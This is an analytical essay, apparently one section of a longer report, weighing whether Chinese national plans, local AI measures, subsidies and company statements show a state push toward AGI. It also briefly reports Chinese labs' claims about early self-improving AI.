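Still, the document does cover frontier research. The item on models supports basic theory, new model architectures and "multi-path technology exploration". Another item calls for faster progress on ultra-large computing clusters, which would be useful for training frontier models. The item on talent encourages people to explore AI's "uncharted territories", the image Xi used in 2018. That item would have supported Johnson's argument better than several of the passages he quotes.

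The follow-up has mostly been about deployment. Economic Daily's *Promoting the Steady and Sustained Development of the “AI Plus” Initiative* (2025) discussed the foundations for large-scale commercial use. In December 2025 eight central bodies drew up the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) of MIIT, the industry ministry. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan for 2026–30, repeats the 90% target. Arcesati has doubts about such percentages, but local officials are copying them into their own plans.

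### One sentence in the 2026 Five-Year Plan

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 encourages innovation in multimodal AI (systems that handle text, images and other inputs), agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence. The same sentence ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

No public government plan ranks higher than this one, but the words have a modest place in its 62 chapters. They appear in the second section of Chapter 12, on models and algorithms.

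Much of the section around the clause on general AI repeats the AI+ opinions' item on models, including basic theory, model architecture and more efficient training. The clause itself is not in the AI+ opinions. Someone added it between August 2025 and March 2026, and it is unlikely to be an accident, because so many officials had to approve the text.

The 15th Five-Year Plan uses a weak verb, "exploring", for general AI. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the word "actively" is not in the Chinese. The planners used stronger language close by. They opened the same section with a call to "accelerate breakthroughs" in basic theory and core technologies, and in the next chapter they told officials to "seize strategic advantages" in industrial applications of AI.

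The most urgent wording in the 15th Five-Year Plan is about technologies other than general AI. *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, finds "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in the passage on chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Better chips would still help anyone trying to build general AI. Trivium inferred what "extraordinary measures" might involve from an article in *Study Times*, the journal of the Central Party School. The article cited American and European chip laws as examples of unconventional means, including massive subsidies.

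The planners seem cautious even about the hardware for a very large training run. EUCLERA's translation refers to "feasibility studies" for ultra-large computing clusters, and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes the planners as exploring whether to build them. A government rushing to reach AGI by scaling up models would surely want those clusters built.

There are at least three published readings of the half-sentence.

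Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the forum, sees a modest, longer-term interest in general AI. She notes that it is in the five-year plan, but that the government's annual work report to the legislature omits AGI altogether, so it was not pressing enough to include in the plan for the year. She also takes the word "pathways" to mean that officials expect the work to take years.

Costigan's argument about timing is good evidence against racing but weaker evidence against a dual-track policy, because a long-term research aim wouldn't normally appear in a list of the year's tasks. She also says the Chinese term means "general-purpose" AI, with "general" referring to what the tool is used for. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of her reading. General-purpose models are already on sale in China, so if the planners meant only that, they would have had little reason to explore paths towards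 it.

Trivium reads the reference as explicit but hedged. It offers two explanations for the hedge. Beijing may not believe that scaling up present systems is the only route, or it may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. The first explanation fits the AI+ opinions, which refer to "multi-path technology exploration", and many Chinese scientists' doubts about language models. The second is harder to check. Trivium also says that agentic AI entered the plan within months of becoming popular, and that this shows how fast Beijing responds. That argument is less convincing, because the AI+ opinions had already set adoption targets for agents the previous August.

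The third reading is in the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, whose author took the sentence as a declaration that China would develop AGI and found it concerning. The author also thought that officials who gave half a sentence to the most important invention in history probably didn't understand what it meant. A commenter objected that the term had been in Chinese plans since 2017 and might only mean general-purpose AI. The author agreed that this changed things, but then relayed a better argument from someone else, that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that five-year plans usually feed into the promotion criteria for provincial leaders and so commit resources.

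If so, the incentive mostly favours applications. A provincial leader can report an adoption rate, and Chongqing has set a target for its own, but it's hard to see what the same leader would report about exploring development paths. The argument would be much stronger if ministries or provinces attached projects, money or deadlines to the clause. The LessWrong author expected more concrete documents to follow.

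Trivium's description is the closest of the three to the text. Officials now accept general AI as a direction for national research, but they have not settled on a route or set a date. Commercial spaceflight is a reason not to dismiss this, since it received one passing mention in 2021 and had a large programme five years later.

Much less can be concluded from how often the planners mention AI of any kind. Martin Chorzempa, in the same forum, counts 52 mentions in the new plan and six in the last one, which is strong evidence that AI has become central to Chinese economic policy. But many of the 52 are mentions of AI+, and only one is of general AI. Analysts also disagree about the tone. Triolo calls AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation, while Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, finds the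 government "remarkably subdued" on the subject.

Chorzempa also thinks phrases such as "storm heavily fortified positions" and winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition" echo American talk of dominance. In EUCLERA's translation, the words about competition appear in the opening chapter, which covers China's development as a whole. "Storm heavily fortified positions" is probably a literal translation of 攻坚, which Chinese officials use for any hard problem. The AI+ opinions use the term when discussing chips, and CSET translates it as "breakthrough". A technologist reading the literal version could easily mistake this everyday bureaucratic word for a call to fight.

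### Was 2026 the first time?

Trivium calls the sentence the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Johnson, writing five months before the plan came out, said that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term 通用人工智能. Both are wrong about the wording, because the State Council's 2017 plan, also a major national policy document, uses the term. Johnson had quoted it two pages earlier.

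Trivium doesn't explain why the same six characters would have meant general-purpose models in the 2017 entry but AGI in the 2026 one, as it would need to if it defended its claim this way. The documents still support the narrower claim that, of the 2017 plan, the AI+ opinions and the new Five-Year Plan, only the last uses the term in its main text as a national goal.

The commenter correctly told the LessWrong author that the term had been in Chinese plans since 2017. The article the commenter linked was also right to say in its title that the 2017 plan did not include a *goal* of building AGI. Heide described this most accurately in 2023, writing that the 2017 plan and its successors "rarely mention" general systems.

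### Johnson's dual-track case

Johnson's article is the fullest attempt to show from documents that Beijing is pursuing AGI. He treats frontier research and the wide use of AI as two inseparable pillars of the Party's strategy. In his view, applications support the research, so the large amount of material about applications doesn't mean that Beijing isn't interested in AGI.

In his account, the 2017 plan made general intelligence a long-term research goal, and Xi's 2018 speech put the plan into operation. Local governments ran pilots from 2020, and research institutes joined in. For example, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute opened an AGI software centre in 2024. By August 2025, he says, the AI+ opinions had written AGI into national planning, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. He calls it a "top-priority project".

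There is good support for the idea that China's AI policy has two pillars, application and research, as long as the second means frontier AI research. The 2017 plan explicitly joins the two, Xi asked for both in 2025, and the AI+ opinions include both. Calling Chinese policy purely practical therefore means ignoring a lot of what these documents say.

Johnson goes wrong when he equates frontier research with AGI. He writes that the 2017 plan defines new-generation AI to include general AI, but the plan only lists the topic in its box. He also cites the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, however, generalization is the ability to handle examples not seen in training, which even a program that only finds tumours in scans needs.

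Johnson's treatment of the AI+ opinions is the most serious problem, because they are supposed to be where AGI became a national goal. They don't mention AGI, so Johnson infers it. He calls the capabilities in the document "AGI-adjacent" and says that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark, but the benchmarks are adoption rates for devices and agents. He also includes this inference in a paraphrase, writing that the State Council wants companies whose operating logic is rooted in "general intelligence", when the Chinese phrase is 基于人工智能, "based on AI".

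Johnson also relies on the grandeur of the language, such as the aim of reshaping how humanity produces and lives, but Chinese planners have written about AI this way for years. He quotes Xi's 2025 statement that AI was deeply changing human production and ways of life as part of the build-up to AGI, though Xi was using a phrase from the 2017 plan.

The central texts have not given general AI steadily more prominence. It appeared in a text box in 2017 and a Politburo readout in 2023, was absent from the AI+ opinions in 2025, and appeared in the main text of the Five-Year Plan in 2026. The 2026 plan supports Johnson, who had predicted that new national programmes would promote large models and had insisted that AGI mattered when many analysts thought it didn't. Its wording also resembles that of the city of Beijing's 2023 measures, which used the phrase "exploring new paths toward AGI", so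 he may well be right that the central government adopts local language.

But the same sentence counts against Johnson's claim that the State Council made AGI a national benchmark in August 2025. If it had, a higher-ranking plan to "explore development paths" seven months later would be a retreat. The plan makes more sense as an early step. The documents support a weaker dual-track reading than Johnson's, in which Beijing puts applications first, also funds frontier research, and has recently begun to name general AI as one possible result of that research.

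### What documents cannot show

Public documents can't rule out a secret programme. The 2017 plan is marked 此件公开发布 ("this document is for public release"), a label officials wouldn't need if they released everything. It openly discusses military uses of AI, including command decisions, war games and equipment, but names no military projects and gives no spending figures. If the army were running an AGI project, the public plans would probably look the same as they do now. A very large project would be harder to hide because it would need chips, power and people, but evidence of it would come from outside these documents.

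These documents are also poor evidence of what leaders privately believe. The readout of the April 2025 session doesn't report what Zheng Nanning recommended or what Politburo members said in the discussion. Zheng has his own theory of AGI, so the subject may well have come up, but nobody outside the room can tell whether Xi found it convincing. Similarly, the clause in the Five-Year Plan could reflect a belief at the top that general AI is coming, or it could be what a science official won in negotiations with colleagues who cared more about manufacturing.

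Views on AGI can also change faster than five-year plans. Rinehart quotes ChinaTalk's observation that some delegates to the legislature were cheering for an AGI "moonshot" in 2023, but that a year later most saw AGI as a distant goal. In 2026 AGI was in the Five-Year Plan, and by November of that year the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* was warning of an intelligence explosion. The next plan isn't due until 2031, and if China's leaders became alarmed about American AGI, they would be unlikely to wait for it.

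## The Beijing and Shanghai measures for general AI

None of the six central texts from 2017 to 2026 is mainly about general AI, but several local ones are, at least by title. The city of Beijing issued measures for general AI in May 2023, Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for it, and Shanghai invited bids for general AI projects in April 2025. In his Jamestown Foundation article, Johnson treats this local activity as the stage at which AGI went from a distant prospect to a policy goal. His dual-track case therefore depends a good deal on what the local plans contain.

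### Beijing's 21 items

Beijing announced its measures on May 30, 2023, at the close of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). The municipal government's English text has 21 items in five groups.

| Items | Subject | What the city undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Compute | draw on cloud companies' capacity; build new computing centres, two of them named; manage several clouds through one platform |
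| 4–6 | Data | assemble training data, especially in Chinese; set up bases for labelling data; crowdsource the finer labelling |
| 7–11 | Models and methods | improve large-model algorithms; build tools for cleaning training data; test models; fit software to AI chips; explore new paths to AGI |
| 12–17 | Applications | use the technology in government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, autonomous driving and running the city |
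| 18–21 | Supervision | try out more flexible regulation; help companies through security reviews; protect networks and personal data; oversee research ethics |

Only item 11 clearly goes beyond large models. It covers basic theory for AGI and new routes to it through general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence.

Johnson calls the measures the first systematic policy below national level to treat AGI as an achievable objective. Heide claimed more narrowly that policy was shifting towards the kind of technology DeepMind and OpenAI were pursuing. Heide noticed that the city called companies' need for compute "urgent" and wanted more research on "intent alignment", which means getting models to do what people intend. Whoever drafted that passage evidently knew what the Western labs were working on. But this kind of alignment also improves chatbots, so the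 city's interest in it doesn't show that the drafters expected human-level AI.

The other reading is that Beijing was subsidising an industry and called it general AI because the term was fashionable. ChinaTalk's Skeptic takes this view of the local plans, pointing to the "relatively boring applications" in the fine print. The companion documents support this reading. The measures carry out the Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub* (2023), whose objectives are mostly about industrial clusters, home-grown technology and new applications. The main target is a core AI industry worth 300 billion yuan ($42.3 billion) by 2025, according to *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (Jin, 2023). That spring the city also started a "General AI Industry Innovation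 Partnership Plan", which Nanhai Today (2023) describes as a way to bring companies together to develop and use large models, for instance on the city's 12345 complaints hotline.

Counting items makes the subsidy reading look stronger than it is. Fourteen of the 21 items cover compute, data, better algorithms and some supervision, which a city would have needed in 2023 whether it wanted AGI or a chatbot industry, so they don't help in choosing between the readings. The six items on applications support the subsidy reading, and item 11 supports Johnson's. The measures are probably best described as an industrial plan for large models that includes a line of AGI research.

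The Politburo's April 2023 line on general AI came a month before the measures and probably affected their title and timing more than their contents. Caixin's *Beijing Government Pledges Support for Homegrown Answer to ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the city government had already promised in February to help local companies match ChatGPT. The city had also been supporting an institute with "general AI" in its name for more than two years.

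### The institute that came first

Zhu Songchun, who had taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China in September 2020 to found BIGAI, the Beijing institute for general AI. The institute's brochure says that Zhu set up special general AI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021, and that the institute and Peking University created a state key laboratory in 2023, with Zhu as its director. It also says that in 2024 the city's annual work report mentioned Tong Tong, the simulated child that Zhu's team is developing.

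BIGAI is better evidence for Johnson than the 2023 measures are. The city and two national ministries backed it before ChatGPT existed, so their support can't have been a response to ChatGPT. Item 11 may partly describe BIGAI. The first route to AGI it lists is the "general intelligent agent", which Zhu's institute was founded to build. The implementation plan assigns research on such agents to "new-type research and development institutions", and BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025) puts the institute in that category. If item 11 does partly describe BIGAI, it continued an existing commitment, and 2023 was less of a turning point for AGI research in Beijing than it appears.

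Officials had not adopted Zhu's theory of AGI, though. Most of the measures support large language models, which Zhu considers a dead end. The city was backing technology that companies could sell, while giving less support to an alternative.

Beijing has since written a similar plan for robots. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, its action plan for embodied AI, opens by calling embodied intelligence an important technical path to general AI. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) also see a nationwide move towards embodied AI as a path to general AI. The Beijing plan calls for better robot "brains", but most of its numerical targets are industrial, and the city could meet those without getting any closer to general AI. They include at least 50 core companies, 50 products in mass production, 100 large-scale applications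 and more than 10,000 robots by 2027.

### Shanghai in 2023 and 2025

Five Shanghai departments issued the city's version in October 2023. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于印发《上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）》的通知* (2023) contains 11 measures for "large models". General AI appears once in the covering notice, as an "ecosystem" to create, and once in the measures, where the first measure supports research on its basic theory, along with AI for science, embodied intelligence and models for running cities.

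The rest of Shanghai's measures are close to Beijing's. Shanghai offered to pay up to 10% of the cost of renting compute for large-model research, promised an alliance for sharing training data, offered help with security reviews, and named nine fields for demonstration projects, from chipmaking to education. The two cities were paying for much the same things, even though the titles of their measures suggest that Beijing wanted AGI in 2023 and Shanghai wanted large models.

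Shanghai used the more ambitious term in April 2025. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) invited bids for "new-generation general AI" tasks. This was a *jiebang guashuai* (揭榜挂帅) competition, in which a government posts a list of problems and organisations apply to solve them. Shanghai listed five directions:

- embodied intelligence, including humanoid robots, mechanical hands, joints and batteries;
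- scientific intelligence, such as models for drug discovery and extreme weather;
- spatial intelligence, for building three-dimensional virtual worlds and helping robots find their way;
- swarm intelligence, for groups of drones, factory equipment and city management;
- brain-inspired intelligence, to reduce energy use and stop models from forgetting old skills as they learn new ones.

Johnson describes these five fields as the subfields of "a comprehensive AGI agenda". The notice gives this description some support, since it says they have gradually become the focus of general AI's development. The fields also match what many Chinese scientists think language models lack.

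The application form is less ambitious. Each project had to belong to one of the five directions. Applicants had to explain their technology's value to industry, but only had to describe how it combined with other kinds of AI "if applicable". Anyone trying to build a general system would have made that combination central. Winners had two years to deliver and would mostly receive introductions to customers, partners and universities. Only "especially high-quality" projects could expect money from the city, and the notice gives no amount.

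### Why cities write such plans

Chinese local governments are expected to turn central policy into projects, and they usually begin by citing it. A draft policy for Beijing's "sub-centre", an administrative district east of the old city, cites the State Council's AI+ opinions and then the city's own plans. It would refund up to 30% of a company's compute costs, with a limit of 500,000 yuan a year.

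Policy titles tend to change when the national slogan does. AI+ entered the national government's work report in 2024, and that July Beijing issued an AI+ plan that cited the general AI measures among the policies it was implementing. Wang (2026) lists the plan's targets for the end of 2025: three to five advanced foundation models, 100 good industry models and 1,000 successful uses. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于贯彻落实国家“人工智能+”行动组织开展2025年度上海市“人工智能+”行动项目申报工作的通知* (2025), a call for AI+ projects, adopts the State Council's six fields of action and eight kinds of support and sets numerical targets for 2027, including at least 200 demonstration projects. Shanghai's "general AI" competition is an exception, because the city chose that term when AI+ was already the national slogan.

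Cities also compete for companies, and a district without incentives risks losing its start-ups to one that has them. In a 2023 draft, the Chengdu Municipal Government proposed paying venture capital firms 2% of what they had invested, up to 10 million yuan, if they brought in an AI company from another province or abroad. In July 2024, Hangzhou's city government raised its compute vouchers to 250 million yuan a year.

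Anhui and Inner Mongolia also held general AI competitions in December 2023, apparently to attract business. According to Johnson, Inner Mongolia held its competition for more than 120 companies in Ulanqab, a city trying to attract data centres. Days later, Anhui hosted a national contest with over 300 teams, and some winners could receive multimillion-dollar subsidies if their projects settled in the province. Anhui would have had less reason to care where the winners worked if it had wanted AGI for its own sake rather than new businesses.

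Officials then have to show results. The Shijingshan District Government's *石景山区促进人工智能大模型产业发展行动计划（2024—2025年）（征求意见稿）*, a draft large-model plan for a district of Beijing, provides for task lists, assigned responsibilities, supervision and evaluation. This favours goals that a district can reach and count within two years, such as registering ten new models, over funding work on a theory of general intelligence, which may produce nothing to report for a decade.

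### Where the money went

The largest sum is for compute. Beijing has paid nearly 100 companies more than 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in compute subsidies since 2023, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). That is around 70 million yuan per company. Under the Beijing Municipal Government's 2024 rules, however, the city's ordinary vouchers covered at most 20% of a compute contract, and a company could claim no more than 2 million yuan a year. Most of the 7 billion must therefore have gone through other programmes, unless CGTN's figure includes more than cash grants.

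Other schemes subsidize the use of models. Beijing's model vouchers refund up to half of what a company, school or hospital spends on access to someone else's model, capped at 5 million yuan a year. The eligible fields include medicine, courts, video games and landscaping. China Daily's *Beijing E-Town's 'AI 20 Policies' ignite industrial innovation* (2025) reports that Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the city, had paid out over 126 million yuan under its own 20 AI policies by December 2025.

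Some of the projects in the 2023 measures now exist. The operator of the Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center, one of the two computing centres in item 2, says the centre is running. It advertises the centre to factories, hospitals, transport authorities and government offices, and says the centre's work is narrowing China's "generational gap" with the United States. So a company that talks about catching up with the United States may mean getting Chinese chips into places such as hospitals.

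Beijing's 2026 voucher rules also cover frontier research, with one of four categories reserved for research institutes working on world models, embodied AI, AI for science or agents. BIGAI appears to qualify. The other three categories are for industrial, open-source and newly registered products.

In the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025), the city and Shanghai AI Laboratory invited proposals for basic research on "general AI large models". They asked for robots that would explore and teach themselves skills, and for models that would "evolve autonomously". A technologist might well suspect that the aim was recursive self-improvement.

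The resulting programme was modest. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *关于2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项的立项通知* (2025) lists 21 one-year projects that share 9.75 million yuan, an average of less than half a million each. Two seem to answer the call for self-evolving models, one on continual learning and the other on a model for diagnosing brain diseases. Three of the 21 are about research policy or tracking the field, including one on how to manage and evaluate the programme.

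That July, Shanghai's measures for widening the use of AI had provided 600 million yuan in compute vouchers, 300 million for using models and 100 million for buying training data. The total is about 100 times the research grants. The comparison is imperfect because the grants were only a first batch and exclude Shanghai AI Laboratory's own spending, and because a lab that wants AGI can also use compute vouchers for training. Still, a city that put general AI first would be unlikely to divide its money like this.

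### The ministry's 1,024 processors

The industry ministry (MIIT) also used the term "general AI" for the 1,024-processor projects that ChinaTalk's Skeptic dismissed as a "rounding error". MIIT's original call, *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), is for a competition like Shanghai's. It lists 12 tasks for general AI and has separate lists for the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces.

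Only one of the 12 tasks was to build a computing cluster, which needed at least 1,024 chips and had to deliver more than 500 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second). In another task, the ministry asked for a training chip capable of at least 500 teraflops, or half a petaflop. A cluster of 1,024 such chips would provide 512 petaflops, just over the target. The ministry probably wanted to prove that the new chips could work together at that scale, so the minimum size is a poor measure of how much compute it hoped China would eventually have.

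The call also differed from a usual funding round, because the notice offers no sum and the ministry asked the local authorities and other bodies that nominated candidates to provide more money and support.

Some of the other tasks were more demanding. By 2025 the ministry wanted language models at the world's advanced level and a multimodal model with a trillion parameters, the values a model learns in training. But none of the 12 tasks requires human-level ability, and four are applications, in manufacturing, public services, scientific research and information security. The Skeptic was therefore right about what "general AI" meant here, although the figure of 1,024 was weak evidence for it.

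The ministry's next list, in the version the Dongguan Municipal Government posted as *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), covers the AI industry and "new industrialisation". General AI is not in its title. Its targets include a training chip with at least 90% of the computing power of the leading international chips by 2027.

### From a city's plan to the country's aims

A local plan is fairly good evidence of what the central government allows. Beijing's officials work in the same city as the Politburo and are unlikely to have put general AI in a title if the leadership had objected to it. Local plans also show what officials think their superiors will reward, and they can preview national wording, as item 11 may have done for the 2026 Five-Year Plan.

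But permission is much weaker than an instruction. Johnson combines Shanghai's April 2025 notice with a new software centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xi's remarks to the Politburo, and concludes that the Party had come to see AGI breakthroughs as attainable. Shanghai's commission dated its notice April 17, eight days before the Politburo met, and cited the national AI strategy and a city regulation on the AI industry as its basis. The notice came from a municipal commission that lists batteries and drone swarms under general AI, so it can't show what the Politburo believes about AGI.

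The local subsidies are also hard to reconcile with a centrally directed race to AGI. A government that put AGI first would want its best labs to have as much compute as possible, and would have little reason to let cities compete for the same start-ups or cap vouchers at 2 million yuan per company. These schemes don't rule out a separate central programme, and they may help a company pursue AGI whatever the city's aim.

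BIGAI's backing from two ministries remains the best local evidence of national interest in AGI. Its state key laboratory is weaker evidence, because China has such laboratories in many fields. The laboratory shows that the state thinks general AI is worth studying, but not that it ranks general AI above those other fields.

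## What Chinese AI companies say, spend and build

Several leaders of Chinese AI companies say openly that they want AGI, and technologists often quote them as evidence that China is racing. But a founder who talks to investors about AGI may be describing a plan or just trying to sell shares, so it helps to compare the statements with how the companies use their money, staff and chips.

### Liang Wenfeng's leaked meeting

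Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek is the hardest of these founders to dismiss, because he talked about AGI before he had outside investors to impress. He funded DeepSeek with his own wealth until 2026. In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview from the year he founded the company, he said AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could do next.

In May 2026 Liang held a four-hour online meeting with investors, and in July a supposed transcript began to circulate on the Chinese internet. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates part of it but warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Bloomberg had not verified it either. Other reporting still gives decent support to the gist of the transcript. A month before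 the leak, Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* reported that Liang had repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI. Fan and Li's sources also said that he suspended a second fundraising round partly out of frustration at online reports of his comments, which suggests that at least some of the comments were real.

In the transcript, Liang says the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model is to help DeepSeek build the one after it. He calls this the fastest route to AGI. For now, he says, the AI works only alongside people, and the main obstacle is continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. He says nobody has found a method that works. He doesn't expect a sudden jump to AGI, but he thinks progress may become "non-linear" as AI speeds up AI research. He sees no limit yet to scaling language models.

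This is much closer to the American picture of AGI than to the view Qian found among Chinese scientists, that AGI needs contact with the physical world. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, Liang considers world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher levels of intelligence. He expects DeepSeek to work on robotics eventually, but only after AI has learned to improve itself.

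Liang wants AGI, but in the leaked minutes he doesn't seem to be racing for it. He expects America to keep its lead in capability while China drives down the price of AI for everyone. His researchers rarely work overtime, and ChinaTalk found no sign that he felt short of time. The dangers of AGI never came up. But a headline in The Information (2026) said that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" DeepSeek into the fundraising. The two accounts are compatible, since a lab that is content to follow may still worry about falling too far behind.

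### The other labs, and talk of self-improvement

The heads of two other start-ups were just as ambitious in quotations ChinaTalk collected for its 2025 debate. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March. In January 2026, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Tsinghua University hosted a summit named AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists Yang and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent among the speakers.

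Eddie Wu of Alibaba gave a commercial reason for wanting AGI. He said in early 2025 that wages make up half of the world's output, so AI that could do most of what people do would create the world's largest industry. That September he presented a roadmap to superintelligence. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a notice of an NBC News article, treats Alibaba's embrace of the idea as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical applications. However, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reports that Chi Zhang, a manager in Alibaba's cloud business, told a Shenzhen conference in June 2026 that China's biggest advantages lay in applications. Zhang runs the unit that serves the finance industry, so this view probably reflects the customers' perspective.

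The companies' vocabulary changed during 2026. The Shanghai Innovation Institute and MiniMax had avoided the Chinese phrase for recursive self-improvement when they described AI helping build AI, but by September Z.ai was using it in a stock exchange announcement. Wallstreetcn's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* gives Z.ai's definition of its own version, "fully self-training": the next GLM model is to train in environments that the previous one built. Models will also generate and check much of the training data, with people inspecting samples, and will help improve the software they run on.

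A few days later Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, announced a first result. In two weeks, GLM-5.3-Flash had tripled the throughput of the system that runs it for users, according to ifeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). Tang wrote that the "smallest loop" of self-improvement now existed, but that Z.ai was still far from full self-improvement. People set the goals, built the feedback environments and reviewed every high-risk change. In one improvement, an agent found and rewrote a piece of code that was calculating the same quantity four times, making it run 1.71 times as fast. This is skilled engineering that makes the model cheaper to run, but not more intelligent.

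In a memo quoted in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*, Tang put AGI research ahead of short-term profit and told staff that "anything short of the summit is failure." By November he was calling recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had been more guarded a year earlier. In Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025), he expected any superintelligence that arrived by 2030 to surpass people only in some respects, and he thought the concept was too vague for him to predict exactly when it would arrive.

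The evidence about Tencent is thinner. SentiSense's *Tencent Open‑Sources 770‑B Hy4 LLM for Coding and Announces Self‑Improvement Loop* reports that the company's Hy4 model helped optimise its own training, an early form of self-improvement confined to research and development. 0dev's *Tencent Releases Hyra-1.0, a Research Agent Capable of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent for scientific and engineering tasks. Both are second-hand product notices. They suggest that Tencent wants to be associated with self-improvement, but they do not show that it has organised its research around the idea.

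*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a report by researchers from Chinese universities and large technology companies, also sets out five stages towards AI that improves without human help (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). The title is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese researchers don't think in these terms, but a visionary last stage is easy to write down, as with the earlier five-level scale for industrial agents.

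### The sceptics

Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, is the best-known doubter. ChinaTalk's Skeptic quoted him as saying that today's most powerful AI was "far from AGI" and that nobody yet knew how to get there. He said this in early 2025 or before, and AI has changed so much since then that his remarks are a poor guide to what he thinks now. He was also talking about how difficult AGI is to build, which doesn't rule out pursuing it. Liang also says that nobody has solved continual learning, and he has still put a fortune into DeepSeek.

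Allen Zhu, a prominent venture capitalist, called believers in AGI "delusional" in early 2024, but in February 2025 he said, "DeepSeek is almost making me believe in AGI." Other investors have moved much further. In 2025 the Skeptic could point out that no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, leaving aside DeepSeek, whose value was unknown. DeepSeek's first funding round in 2026 valued it at roughly $50 billion.

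This shows that investors now believe in DeepSeek, but they didn't need to believe in AGI to back its ambitious research. Liang told them that if technical progress stopped, selling access to the existing models could support a listed company on its own.

### What the companies spend

The figures people usually quote are from early 2025. Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous ten. The Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years. As the Skeptic pointed out, the bank's support covers chips, robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as AI models. It also includes loans, insurance and leasing, so it is very different from a research budget of the same size.

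Tencent spent more in the first nine months of 2026 than Alibaba had planned to spend in an average year. Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026) puts Tencent's third-quarter capital spending at 81.4 billion yuan, up from 13.0 billion a year earlier. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Tencent expects its spending to stay near this level for another year.

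| Company or group | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (plan) | 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion | three years from 2025 | cloud and AI hardware |
| Bank of China (plan) | 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion | five years from 2025 | finance for the whole AI industry |
| Tencent (actual) | 166 billion yuan, about $25 billion | January to September 2026 | mainly computing, but also land, offices and intellectual property |
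| Z.ai (net proceeds of one fundraising) | HK$39.3 billion, about $5 billion | to June 2028 | models, compute, acquisitions and working capital |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (plans) | $650 billion | 2026 | AI |

The American total, from Brookings, averages about $40 billion a quarter for each of the four companies, compared with about $12 billion for Tencent in its record quarter. The gap is still large but narrower than in early 2025, when the Skeptic compared Alibaba's $17.5 billion a year with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024.

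Capital spending is weak evidence of motive in both China and the United States, because companies can use the same data centre to train a frontier model or answer customers' questions. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company's new infrastructure was mainly for launching AI businesses, though it could also be used to train future models. One of those businesses is an assistant that Tencent hopes to offer to all 1.4 billion users of its messaging app WeChat. Amazon's and Microsoft's data centres serve paying customers too, so it would be unfair to count all American spending as AGI spending while discounting China's.

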